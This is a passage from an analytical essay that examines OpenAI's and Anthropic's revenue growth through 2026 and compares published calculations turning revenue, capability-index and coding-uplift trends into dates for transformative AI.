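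| Start of 2025 | $1 billion (company-stated) | $5.5 billion (by subtraction) | $6.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | $9 billion (company-stated) | $20 billion (company-stated) | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | $65 billion (leaked) | over $40 billion (leaked) | $105 billion |
| September 30, 2026 | $71 billion (company-stated) | almost $50 billion (company-stated) | about $121 billion |
| October 31, 2026 | $81 billion (company-stated) | about $50 billion (leaked) | about $131 billion |

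By their calculation, the total grew 3.1x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual pace of 7.5x in the first part of 2026. They call the acceleration astonishing but warn that the totals combine Anthropic's gross figures with OpenAI's net ones. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* reports that OpenAI's September figure was $68 billion on the basis meant to match Anthropic's, so using gross figures for both companies would raise the total from $121 billion to $139 billion. OpenAI has not published gross figures for earlier dates, so no one outside the company can calculate a growth rate on that basis.

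The earliest figures are also uncertain, OpenAI's more so than Anthropic's. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) gives $87 million for Anthropic in January 2024. Steady growth from there to $1 billion would have produced $374 million of revenue during 2024, close to the audited $386 million. For OpenAI at the end of 2023, Epoch AI has used both $1.6 billion and $2 billion. With the lower figure, the combined total grew about 3.9x in 2024, and more than half of the apparent acceleration between 2024 and 2025 disappears.

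You and Bye also noticed signs of slowing within 2026. The total nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. They caution against taking these calculations literally because the dates and amounts are uncertain, but the later figures also suggest slowing. From August to the end of October, the total rose by 25%, an annual pace of 2.4x to 2.9x depending on whether the August figure describes the start or the middle of the month. Measured from the start of the year to October 31, the pace drops from 7.5x to 5.9x.

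Part of the acceleration also comes from adding the companies together. The combined growth rate of a faster-growing company and a slower one rises as the faster one becomes a larger share of the total, even if neither company speeds up. In 2025, Anthropic grew 9x and OpenAI about 3.6x, for a combined 4.7x. Had both repeated those rates in 2026, their combined revenue would have grown 5.3x. The actual pace through October was only a little higher than that, because Anthropic sped up but OpenAI slowed down, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. To match 2025's combined growth, the total would need to reach about $141 billion by the end of December.

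### How the growth rate depends on the choice of data

A forecaster can find support in these records for growth anywhere from 2x to 14x a year:

| Measure | Period | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, run rate | March–December 2023 | 13.8x |
| OpenAI, run rate | End of 2023–August 2025 | 3.2x |
| OpenAI, run rate | End of 2025–November 2026 | 2.7x |
| Anthropic, run rate | During 2025 | 9x |
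| Anthropic, run rate | End of 2025–October 2026 | 14x |
| Both, run rate | Start of 2024–October 2026 | 4.3x |
| Both, run rate | End of 2025–October 2026 | 5.9x |
| Anthropic, recognized revenue | 2024 to 2025 | 12x |
| Anthropic, recognized revenue | First nine months, 2025 to 2026 | 13x |
| OpenAI, recognized revenue | Third quarter, 2025 to 2026 | nearly 3x |
| OpenAI, recognized revenue | Q1 to Q2 2026, annualized | 1.9x |
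| Both, recognized revenue | Q2 to Q3 2026, annualized | 4.8x |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025), which fitted two curves to OpenAI's reported run rates, one with constant growth and one that allowed a single change in the growth rate. The statistical test penalizes the more complicated curve, so it selects a break only when adding one clearly improves the fit. It found a break at the end of 2023, when the burst of subscriptions after ChatGPT's launch had faded. Starting the series in early 2023 includes that burst and gives a much higher average growth rate than starting in 2024.

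Anthropic's nine-month comparison still gives 13x because it measures all of 2026 so far against a period when the company was tiny. The multiple would have been almost as high if sales had stopped growing in September. Annualized quarterly growth responds to changes sooner but swings widely, as the 144% and 47% quarters show.

The combined run rate since the start of 2024 is the most defensible of these for a forecast about AI in general. It includes one period of slow growth and one of rapid growth for each company, leaves out ChatGPT's launch, and is not affected when one company takes customers from the other. Its average of 4.3x is still on the high side for predicting future growth, since it includes the years when both companies were small.

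### What customers pay for

According to Sacra, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion from usage fees (79% of revenue) and $6.9 billion from subscriptions (21%) in the first nine months of 2026. Subscriptions made up 17% of revenue in 2025, so they have grown faster than usage fees. The 11,900 customers that spent at least $100,000 over the 12 months to September accounted for 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest.

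Revenue from coding is harder to isolate because customers can pay for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, either through a subscription or by usage. The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025) reports that Claude Code was bringing in over $200 million a year in July 2025, soon after its wide release. Patience reports later levels of $1 billion and then more than $2.5 billion. These figures understate Anthropic's revenue from coding because they leave out other coding tools that run on Claude. Cursor, an AI coding program, raised its annualized revenue tenfold to $500 million between November 2024 and June 2025, and part of that went to Anthropic for its models.

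The sources of OpenAI's revenue are less well documented. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November 2026 that growth in the enterprise business had doubled by the end of the third quarter. CNA, citing Axios' unnamed sources, reported that consumer revenue grew by more in that quarter than in all of 2025. If both claims are right, the quarter's growth did not come only from coding or office work. Advertising in ChatGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2026, reached $3 billion a year, about 6% of the company's run rate. That is still too small to weaken the claim that customers are paying for what the models do, but it grew from nothing within a year.

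Price cuts hide some of the growth in use. Anthropic estimated that lower prices reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. At the old prices, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47% if customers had bought just as much, though they would probably have bought somewhat less.

### The rest of the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic account for only part of AI revenue. In early 2025, Microsoft's AI business was reportedly bringing in $13 billion a year, twice the two companies' combined run rate. Some of that came from reselling OpenAI's models. Epoch AI, which reports the figure, leaves such resales out of its estimates of developers' revenue. It also leaves out what Google gains from using its own models in search, which it suggests could be much larger than Google's sales of the models to outside customers.

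The most thorough estimate of total revenue comes from the research firm Exponential View. It estimates that the generative AI industry earned $110 billion over 12 months and had reached an annual pace of about $175 billion by June 2026. The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* explains how the firm avoids counting money twice. When a customer pays Cursor $100, about $60 goes to Anthropic or OpenAI, and about $30 of that goes to a cloud company. Exponential View credits each company only with what it keeps, which is $40 for Cursor, $30 for the model developer and $30 for the cloud company.

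*The State of the AI Economy*, a summary posted on a forum for investment professionals, gives the $110 billion as revenue for 2025 and the $175 billion as expected revenue for 2026, which would mean the industry is growing only 1.6x a year. But it also reports growth of about 35% a quarter for more than a year, or 3.3x annually. That fits much better if the $110 billion is a trailing total and the $175 billion is the current annual pace. Even 3.3x is well below the combined growth of OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies are gaining market share, so their growth overstates how fast total spending on AI is rising.

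In *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, DeLong cites Exponential View's estimate that customers paid about $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI together recorded $10.4 billion that quarter, about a third as much.

Other counts are lower because they cover less. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* describes a database in which 34 AI startups earned nearly $80 billion a year, up 112% in six months. That total includes both Cursor and the AI developers it pays, so it counts some money twice, and it excludes large companies such as Microsoft and Google. Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, counted only business sales supported by company filings or executives' statements, removed the overlaps and arrived at $63 billion to $73 billion as of May 2026. He presents this as a minimum, and the true total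 is probably well above it, but the gap between $73 billion and $175 billion shows roughly how much of the industry's revenue is known only from estimates.

### Comparison with earlier companies

According to You and Bye, technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue extremely rarely double it in a year. Both frontier developers have more than doubled theirs in a year at many times that size. Snowflake, a data-storage company celebrated for its success, took six quarters to go from a run rate of $1 billion to $2 billion. Anthropic took about one quarter, and reached $3 billion two months later. At that point, Alex Clayton, an investor at Meritech, said he had studied the stock-market listings of over 200 software companies and never seen such growth, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*.

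The contrast is greater at higher revenues. ByteDance took five years to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue, while Anthropic's run rate went from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months. Run rates overstate annual revenue for a company growing this fast, but Anthropic's recognized revenue also grew about 13-fold in a year.

Some of the difference has little to do with AI's abilities. Anthropic sells about half of its output through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose business customers can add Claude to an account they already have. Earlier software companies more often had to win each customer and negotiate each contract themselves. Claude is also expensive to run and improve. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. Ordinary software costs little to supply to one more customer, so a dollar of Anthropic's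 revenue represents less profit than a dollar of Snowflake's would at the same stage. Revenue is therefore a poor way to compare the companies' success as businesses, but it still measures what customers will pay for the product, and none of these earlier companies came close to Anthropic on that measure.

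## Calculating a date from a revenue curve

To turn a revenue record into a date, a forecaster needs three numbers: present annual revenue R, a growth factor g, and a threshold revenue T. The threshold is the annual revenue that the forecaster takes as a sign that transformative AI has arrived. After t years of steady growth, revenue is R × g^t. Setting this equal to T and taking logarithms gives the wait:

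Years to threshold = ln(T/R) / ln g

OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $131 billion at the end of October 2026. It would have to grow about 153-fold to reach $20 trillion. To find how long that would take at 3x a year, divide the natural logarithm of 153 (5.03) by that of 3 (1.10). The result is 4.6 years, which gives a date of mid-2031. At 1.5x a year, it would take 12.4 years, until early 2039.

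The starting figure mixes Anthropic's gross revenue with OpenAI's net revenue. Using OpenAI's gross figure of $68 billion would raise the total to $149 billion but bring the date forward by only about six weeks at 3x annual growth. Whether T refers to a run rate or a full year's revenue matters more, because at 3x, revenue over the preceding 12 months passes any threshold about five and a half months after the run rate does.

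### Five published calculations

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, You and Bye, Erdil, and the AI Futures Project as a group have each made a calculation of this kind. The last column below shows each calculation redone from the latest revenue with the same threshold and growth factor, except that Erdil's growth factor is replaced with the chipmaker Nvidia's growth over the past year.

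| Forecast | Starting revenue | Growth factor | Threshold | Published result | Result from latest revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen, early 2026 | Anthropic, $10 billion | 10x | $100 billion to $10 trillion | End of 2026 to end of 2028 | December 2026 to December 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Frontier developers, $20 billion | 4.1x | $100 trillion | End of 2031 | Mid-2031 |
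| You and Bye, August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, $105 billion | 3x | Size of the world economy | About six years | Start of 2033 |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | AI companies' US sales, $10 billion | 3x | $600 billion | Early to mid-2029 | Late 2028 |
| Erdil, April 2025 | Nvidia's revenue | Past trend | $20 trillion | 2032 to 2033 | Early 2032 |

None of these forecasters treats the calculation alone as a prediction. Larsen takes the argument seriously but thinks growth will probably slow, and the AI Futures Project admits there is something silly about the method. The two developers' combined run rate has more than quadrupled in 2026, but the dates have barely moved since publication because each calculation already assumed very fast growth.

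Larsen's dates are the nearest because he used the fastest-growing company, Anthropic. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, which the audited accounts confirm. He guessed that the leading company would be earning $100 billion to $10 trillion a year when AGI arrived. He defined AGI as the point at which AI research would slow down more if the AIs disappeared than if the humans did. He chose the lower limit because he thought AGI was unlikely in 2026. For the upper limit, he reasoned that if one company earned $10 trillion, about a tenth of world output, the whole AI industry would probably earn half of world output or more. Half seems too high at present market shares. Anthropic had roughly a third of the $175 billion that Exponential View estimated for generative AI revenue in mid-2026, so $10 trillion for Anthropic would suggest about $30 trillion for the industry,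 or a quarter of world output.

So far, Anthropic has stayed ahead of Larsen's curve. Tenfold growth from $10 billion would have given it a run rate of $68 billion on October 31, but the actual figure was $81 billion. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Anthropic would reach $100 billion by the end of the year, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). Reaching that figure would not show that AGI had arrived, even on Larsen's definition. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), but AI research also involves choosing experiments and interpreting their results.

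Extrapolating from whichever company is growing fastest is risky. At the end of 2023, that company was OpenAI, whose run rate had been growing at 13.8x a year and had reached at most $2 billion. At that pace it would have passed $100 billion in mid-2025, but in August 2025 it was $13 billion. One person who replied to Larsen pointed out that his trend also implies Anthropic would be making $10 trillion a year at the end of 2028, against a projected $800 billion for OpenAI. Customers and investors would have to let one developer get that far ahead, and OpenAI would profit from selling its computing power to Anthropic long before then.

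The AI Futures Project avoided this problem by using the revenue of several developers. Its starting figure of $20 billion was somewhat low, since You and Bye later put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026. Growth of 4.1x a year from $30 billion would have reached about $97 billion by the end of October, so the actual $131 billion is about a third above the trend. But restarting the calculation from $131 billion brings the date forward by only half a year.

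The calculation by You and Bye is the most recent, so there is little new revenue data to test it against. From August to October, the combined run rate grew at an annual pace of 2.4x to 2.9x, slightly slower than the 3x they assumed. They also describe milestones on the same path that readers can check long before its final date. The largest developers would match the biggest technology companies' revenue in one to two years, and in less than four years, their revenue would equal one year's growth in the world economy.

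Greenblatt used a much lower threshold because he was forecasting AI's effect on output, not its sales. He assumed that AI companies would earn about $20 billion in 2025, half of it in the United States, and that each dollar of revenue would correspond to $10 of GDP, because customers get more value than they pay for. US revenue of $600 billion would then mean that AI accounted for $6 trillion, or 20%, of US GDP. His revenue estimate for 2025 was close, since the two developers earned almost $18 billion. The US share may be more than half, however. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports that Anthropic billed 72% of its revenue in the United States in the first half of 2026. If the same share applied to both developers, the updated date would be mid-2028 instead of late 2028.

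The assumed tenfold effect on GDP is harder to check. Greenblatt allowed that the right multiplier might be 5, which would delay his date by about eight months, or 3, which would delay it by about a year. He gave roughly a 35% chance that revenue would both exceed $600 billion before 2030 and grow at least exponentially until AI reached a fifth of US GDP. He concluded that extrapolation makes a very short timeline plausible but cannot rule out a very long one, since progress might slow.

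### Nvidia as the series

Erdil extrapolated Nvidia's revenue because the company publishes quarterly accounts and sells to all kinds of AI companies, so its sales do not depend on which developer is ahead. To estimate when AI would automate all remote work, he used the wages paid for that work as his threshold. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, according to the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman. Multiplying these shares by US GDP gives $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the same shares worldwide would give $30 trillion. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer remote jobs.

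Erdil found that steady percentage growth would take Nvidia's annualized revenue to $20 trillion in seven to eight years. But its growth since early 2023 looked more like a straight line, with annualized revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter. At that rate, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years. Erdil thought this was clearly too pessimistic and preferred a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

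Nvidia has since grown much faster than the straight line. It reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026, or $463 billion at an annual rate. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) gives $57 billion for the same quarter a year earlier. Annualized revenue rose by an average of $59 billion a quarter over that year, about three times the increase Erdil had observed. If revenue kept doubling about once a year, it would reach an annual rate of $20 trillion in early 2032, near the early end of his geometric estimate.

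This is evidence against the linear trend but weaker evidence about Erdil's preferred path. If the growth rate fell by 30% per doubling from its present level, Nvidia would reach the threshold in about 2043, compared with 2045 for his original median of about 20 years. Nvidia also forecasts some slowing, with revenue of $130 billion in the next quarter, up 12% after a 20% increase, though companies often set such forecasts low enough to beat.

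Erdil's $20 trillion threshold is also a poor match for Nvidia's revenue. It is what employers pay for remote work, but Nvidia would receive only part of what they paid for AI to do the same work. Developers and cloud companies would keep some of the money and spend some on electricity, buildings and other firms' chips. If half of the $20 trillion reached Nvidia, the threshold would be $10 trillion, which the company would hit about a year sooner. On the other hand, customers buy chips before they earn anything from them. In their latest quarters, Nvidia took in more than four times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so its revenue partly reflects what investors expect AI to earn later.

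### How growth and the threshold affect the date

This table shows how many years the two developers' combined run rate would take to grow from $131 billion at the end of October 2026 to each threshold. The 4.3x column uses their average growth since the start of 2024.

| Threshold | 1.5x a year | 2x | 3x | 4.3x | 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 5.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| $10 trillion | 10.7 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
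| $20 trillion | 12.4 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| $40 trillion | 14.1 | 8.3 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| $118 trillion | 16.8 | 9.8 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

The date depends more on the growth factor than on the threshold. At 3x a year, raising the threshold from $1 trillion to $118 trillion, the size of the world economy in 2025, adds a little over four years. Keeping the threshold at $20 trillion and lowering growth from 3x to 1.5x adds almost eight years. Doubling the threshold adds one doubling time, about eight months at 3x. Lowering growth from 3x to 1.5x makes every doubling, and therefore the whole wait, 2.7 times as long.

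The formula also assumes that g stays constant, which may be its weakest assumption. Erdil's rule of a fixed percentage fall in the growth rate per doubling gives a simple way to relax it. If s is that fall, N is the number of doublings still needed, and d is how long a doubling takes at the present rate, then:

Years to threshold = d × ((1 − s)^(−N) − 1) / −ln(1 − s)

From $131 billion, reaching $20 trillion takes 7.25 doublings. With growth of 3x at the start, each takes 0.63 years at first, and the results are:

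| Fall in the growth rate per doubling | Years to $20 trillion | Annual growth when revenue reaches $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 3.0x |
| 10% | 6.9 | 2.2x |
| 20% | 11.4 | 1.8x |
| 30% | 22 | 1.5x |

All four cases begin with the same revenue and growth, but their dates span more than 17 years. Reaching $1 trillion in AI revenue while still growing 1.5x a year would be an extraordinary commercial success, but on this path full automation of remote work would be decades away. Short timelines require growth to slow very little or to speed up again after slowing. It is unclear from recent figures which path revenue is on. The combined run rate grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, but OpenAI's run rate stalled in the autumn of 2026 and was behind an internal year-end target, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Trails Internal Year-End Revenue-Growth Target as 2026 Nears* (2026).

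Another way to check an extrapolation is to add up the revenue it predicts along the way. Growth of 3x from $131 billion would bring the two developers about $35 trillion in total by the end of 2031. Mint reports that the research firm IDC estimates AI's cumulative effect on the world economy through that year at $22.5 trillion, and that Anthropic considers this figure probably too low. IDC could be wrong, but extrapolating 3x growth implies that two companies' sales alone will exceed its estimate for the whole world economy by more than half.

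### Does large revenue imply AGI?

AGI would probably bring its developer very large revenue. A company that could offer a substitute for any remote worker would have customers in every industry, and one participant in the discussion of Larsen's argument expected its revenue to quickly pass $1 trillion and then $10 trillion a year. That revenue could still be delayed if the developer kept its best model for its own research or lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted it. Greenblatt also allowed that AI could become very powerful before it earned massive revenue.

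Price competition could keep revenue low even after AI had automated most office work. Suppose AI could do all the remote work for which employers now pay $20 trillion, and competition among developers cut the price by 90%. If employers bought the same amount of work, developers would earn only $2 trillion. If revenue tripled every year, it would reach $2 trillion about two years before it reached $20 trillion. Employers might buy much more work at the lower price, so revenue could be higher than $2 trillion. But a threshold based on wages assumes that developers will be paid roughly what workers are paid now, and there is no strong reason to expect that.

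The same caution applies to Anthropic's $40 trillion estimate for knowledge work, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes as about a third of a $117.2 trillion world economy. A company selling shares has an incentive to present its potential market as large, and the estimate does not show how much customers would pay AI developers to do that work.

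The reverse inference, from large revenue to AGI, is weaker at the low end of Larsen's range. Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year and Toyota about $330 billion, and neither is close to building AGI. A defender of revenue thresholds can reasonably answer that Walmart grew by taking a larger share of what people already bought, while AI developers sell a new kind of service. But $100 billion is still a poor threshold, because many new products have earned that much by being useful for a few purposes.

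Revenue of $10 trillion would be better evidence of AGI, but there are still exceptions. The world spends enormous sums on engineering, medicine and law. An AI that excelled in those fields might earn trillions if its developer had little competition, even if it could not do skilled manual work, or could not improve AI itself. Models only slightly better than today's might also earn that much if they had long enough to spread, so one defender of Larsen's argument proposed a deadline, under which $10 trillion would count as a sign of AGI if OpenAI or Anthropic earned it by 2029. Several of the published calculations give an amount but no deadline.

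### The puppy that outgrows Clifford

One commenter accused Larsen of circular reasoning and compared the argument to one about a puppy that had doubled in size over a few weeks. If the puppy kept growing at that rate, it would become larger than Clifford, the giant red dog of the children's books. Only a mutant super-puppy could grow that large, so the puppy must be a mutant super-puppy. The commenter made the same joke about Uber, saying that if its revenue curve were extended far enough, half the world's population must soon be driving for the company.

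Larsen replied that people know from experience that puppies stop growing, whereas AI could in principle do everything that humans do in the economy. The commenter accepted this difference but said the argument was still circular. Someone who thinks AGI is 20 years away will not expect $10 trillion in revenue before then, whatever the trend suggests, so the proponent might as well directly give the reasons for expecting AGI.

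The best reply in that discussion was to remove the word AGI. Revenue growth measures how quickly AI is becoming more useful to customers, and the argument is then only that, if this continues, Claude will take over large parts of the economy within a few years. The commenter said this was exactly the edit they wanted. This version is no longer circular, but it depends on growth continuing, which the reader still needs a reason to believe.

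Past growth can supply part of that reason. The developers' growth so far is evidence that AI differs from most earlier products, but the $10 trillion at the end of an extrapolated curve is not, since nobody has observed it. Similarly, if the puppy were already the size of a horse, its owner could tell from its size alone that it was no ordinary dog, but it might still stop growing before it reached the size of a house.

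### Why revenue is not a share of GDP

Dividing AI developers' revenue by GDP overstates their share of the economy. GDP counts only value added, which is a company's sales minus what it buys from other companies. Revenue includes those purchases, so the revenues of all companies together come to far more than GDP. The two developers' $131 billion equals about 0.1% of a $118 trillion world economy, and several of the extrapolations end when that ratio approaches 100%.

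In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent more than half of its revenue on compute, most of which it buys from other companies, and at least another 17% on fees to channel partners. That left value added of roughly 29% of revenue. If this proportion stayed the same, a company with $10 trillion in revenue would add less than $3 trillion of value. That is about 2.5% of the present world economy, while its revenue would equal 8.5%.

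The chipmakers and cloud companies that supply Anthropic add much of the remaining value, and a forecaster interested in the whole AI industry should include them. However, most of Anthropic's customers are businesses, for which Claude is an expense. Suppose a law firm that pays an agency $50,000 a year to summarize documents switches to Claude at the same price. AI revenue rises by $50,000, but the firm produces no more than before, and GDP doesn't change unless the agency's staff find other work. If Claude costs only $10,000, AI revenue rises by less, but the economy benefits more because the firm can spend the $40,000 it saves on something else.

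The ratio of revenue to GDP therefore overstates AI's effect when AI merely replaces something of equal value, and understates it when customers gain much more than they pay. Greenblatt uses a multiplier of 10 to try to account for the understatement. If revenue grows 3x per year, this makes the calculated date about two years earlier than counting each dollar of revenue as one dollar of GDP.

GDP would also grow while revenue was catching up. If nominal world GDP grew 5% a year instead of staying constant, the two developers' revenue would take about three and a half months longer to match it at 3x annual growth, and more than two years longer at 1.5x. AI that earned close to that much would probably speed up GDP growth too, so revenue would take even longer to catch up. The developers' revenue could therefore remain well below world GDP long after AI had transformed the economy.

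## Linking revenue to model capability

A forecaster can estimate how much revenue has come with each gain in model capability, forecast capability, and calculate future revenue from that. Unlike extrapolating revenue over time, this method takes account of what the models can do. If a chip shortage slowed progress next year, the capability-based forecast would show slower revenue growth, while the extrapolation over time would not change.

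### From a capability score to a date

The AI Futures Project published a model of this kind in August 2026. It measures ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The group assumes that ECI rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, which is the computing power a developer would need to train an equally capable model using methods from a fixed earlier date. If researchers find a way to train the same model with half the chips, a developer's effective compute doubles even if it buys no new chips.

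The group starts by fitting an exponential curve to the leading developer's run rate. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI:

Revenue = present revenue × 10^(ECI points gained / 15)

It then guesses how much the leading developer will be earning when it reaches the automated coder milestone, the point at which AI is worth more to the developer than its human software engineers. The curve converts that revenue into an ECI score, and the rest of the model forecasts when effective compute will be high enough to reach that score. The forecast allows for slower data centre construction and for AI speeding up AI research.

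In August, the group put ECI at 161, rising by 15 points a year. At that pace, the formula gives revenue growth of 10x a year, which matches Anthropic's record over several years. But the group expects growth to slow soon, and it estimates the current rate at 5x to 7x a year. This estimate is a judgement meant to allow for factors the curve leaves out, such as the share of computing power that developers use to serve customers and the profit they make on it. At 6x a year, revenue would grow tenfold for every 19-point rise in ECI.

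Growth is slower when measured over a longer period. OpenAI had the highest run rate at the start of 2024, about $2 billion, and Anthropic had the highest at the end of October 2026, $81 billion. The leader's revenue therefore grew 3.7x a year. Anthropic's own 10x figure is higher because it includes years when the company was very small and far behind the leader. If ECI rose 15 points a year throughout, the leader's revenue grew tenfold for every 26 points. In 2026 alone, though, the leader's run rate rose from $20 billion to $81 billion in ten months, an annual pace of 5.4x, which is within the group's range.

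To see how the method works, take $1 trillion as an example of a threshold. That is 12.3 times Anthropic's run rate, and the base-10 logarithm of 12.3 is 1.09. At 15 points per tenfold, ECI has to rise by 1.09 × 15, or about 16 points. This takes 1.1 years if ECI rises 15 points a year, and 1.6 years if it slows to 10. The other rows repeat the calculation with the slower rates:

| ECI points for a tenfold rise in revenue | Points needed to reach $1 trillion | Years at 15 points a year | Years at 10 points a year |
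|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (the group's fit) | 16 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 19 (6x a year at today's pace) | 21 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 26 (leading developer since 2024) | 29 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

If capability progress slows from 15 points a year to 10, reaching any given level takes 50% longer. On the group's fit, revenue growth also falls from 10x a year to 4.6x. A forecaster who expects progress to slow can use this to say how much later the date should be, which extrapolating over calendar time does not allow.

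However, the past fit between ECI and revenue does not prove that capability drives revenue. If ECI rises by about the same amount every year, a curve based on the date, or on anything else that rose steadily over the same years, fits past revenue just as well. Forecasts based on ECI and on the date differ only when progress speeds up or slows down.

Growth over shorter periods provides a rough test of the fit. With ECI rising steadily at 15 points a year, the fit implies revenue growth of 78% a quarter. Anthropic's revenue has grown by an average of almost 90% a quarter since the start of 2025, but growth in individual quarters ranged from less than 50% to more than 140%. Irregular model releases could explain some of this variation, but not all of it.

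### Coding uplift and time horizons

The AI Futures Project has two other ways of estimating the level of ability at which the automated coder arrives. One extrapolates coding uplift, and the other uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete.

In the simplest version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially; the 1 is subtracted because an uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference to engineers' speed. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that uplift is now 2x, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to 20x. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. Using 32x, the median in the group's full model, adds only three and a half months.

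The AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight, mainly because its level at the automated coder milestone is the easiest of the three to estimate. For time horizons, nobody knows which task length would correspond to the milestone, or whether any finite length would. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply time horizons will accelerate as effective compute grows, which can change the predicted date enormously. The group expects uplift to stay closer to a plain exponential. It says that time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and objects that revenue measures coding ability less directly.

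These are good reasons for a milestone that concerns coding, but the uncertainty about uplift is mostly about its present value. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, the low end of a METR trial with programmers, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4x in an April 2026 survey. His calculation gives a date in spring 2030 if it starts from 1.04x and September 2027 if it starts from 4x. Counting code doesn't establish the present uplift either. Mint reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but hardly anyone would conclude that the company's engineering was going 45 times faster. By contrast, outsiders now know Anthropic's present revenue quite precisely, but can only guess what it will be when the automated coder arrives.

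### Why the three methods agree

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same date. He had guessed the parameters without working out what they implied, and the agreement made him slightly more confident in the forecast. The raw measurements come from METR's tests, estimates of engineers' speed, and payments from customers, so the dates could have been far apart if one of these series had been badly misleading.

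But the three methods share much of their calculation. Each method sets only the level of ability required, and the same model of chips, researchers and algorithms then turns that level into a date. If the model's forecast of growth in effective compute is too high, all three dates will be too early. All three methods also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments deliberately slowing it.

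The same few people also chose the parameters for every method. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. But one of them, Eli Lifland, had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. Anthropic's surveys alone suggested about two months, or three and a half after correcting for the fact that the newest model they covered was ahead of the long-term trend in ability.

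Fast exponential growth also makes it easy for forecasts to agree. If revenue grows 6x a year, two forecasters whose threshold revenues differ by a factor of ten will get dates only 1.3 years apart. Even careless guesses could therefore have landed within a year or two of the uplift method's answer.

Kokotajlo sees further support in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. Events seem to be moving at about 75% of the speed it described, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027. A speed of 60% would put it in early 2028. This comparison is a useful check on whether the group's forecasts are going wrong, but it still relies on the same people's judgement. His colleagues were less reassured. Lifland moved his own forecast later to allow for mistakes in the model, because the previous version had given December 2028 for a similar milestone and he now thinks his own guess of 2030 was better.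 Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

The agreement is therefore weak evidence for the date. It would be stronger if separate groups had chosen the parameters for each method.

### Progress or diffusion?

The revenue method works best if revenue growth comes from better models. If most of the growth comes from the spread of existing models, a forecaster could mistake that spread for a sign that transformative AI is approaching.

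Sales by model generation look like direct evidence on the link between model capability and revenue. *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter, and the company says each new version of Claude has boosted sales. Azhar (2026) cites the same share in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* and concludes that new models seem key to starting growth.

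In a company growing this fast, however, most revenue comes from spending added in the past six months. If existing customers had kept spending the same amount on the same models, and only additional spending had gone to new ones, new models would have earned 82% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 72% in the third, close to the reported share. If sales had been flat but every customer had switched to the latest version, the share would have been 100%. The reported share shows that customers move to new models quickly, but not how much they would have spent without them.

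Spending on Vercel, a platform that lets software developers send requests to many different models, is more informative. Open models, which anyone can download, handled more than half of the text on Vercel in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending. According to Epoch AI, open models are about four months behind closed ones such as Anthropic's. So these customers used cheaper models for much of their work but still paid a large premium for a small lead in ability. However, Vercel's customers can switch models unusually easily, and customers elsewhere may care less about having the latest one.

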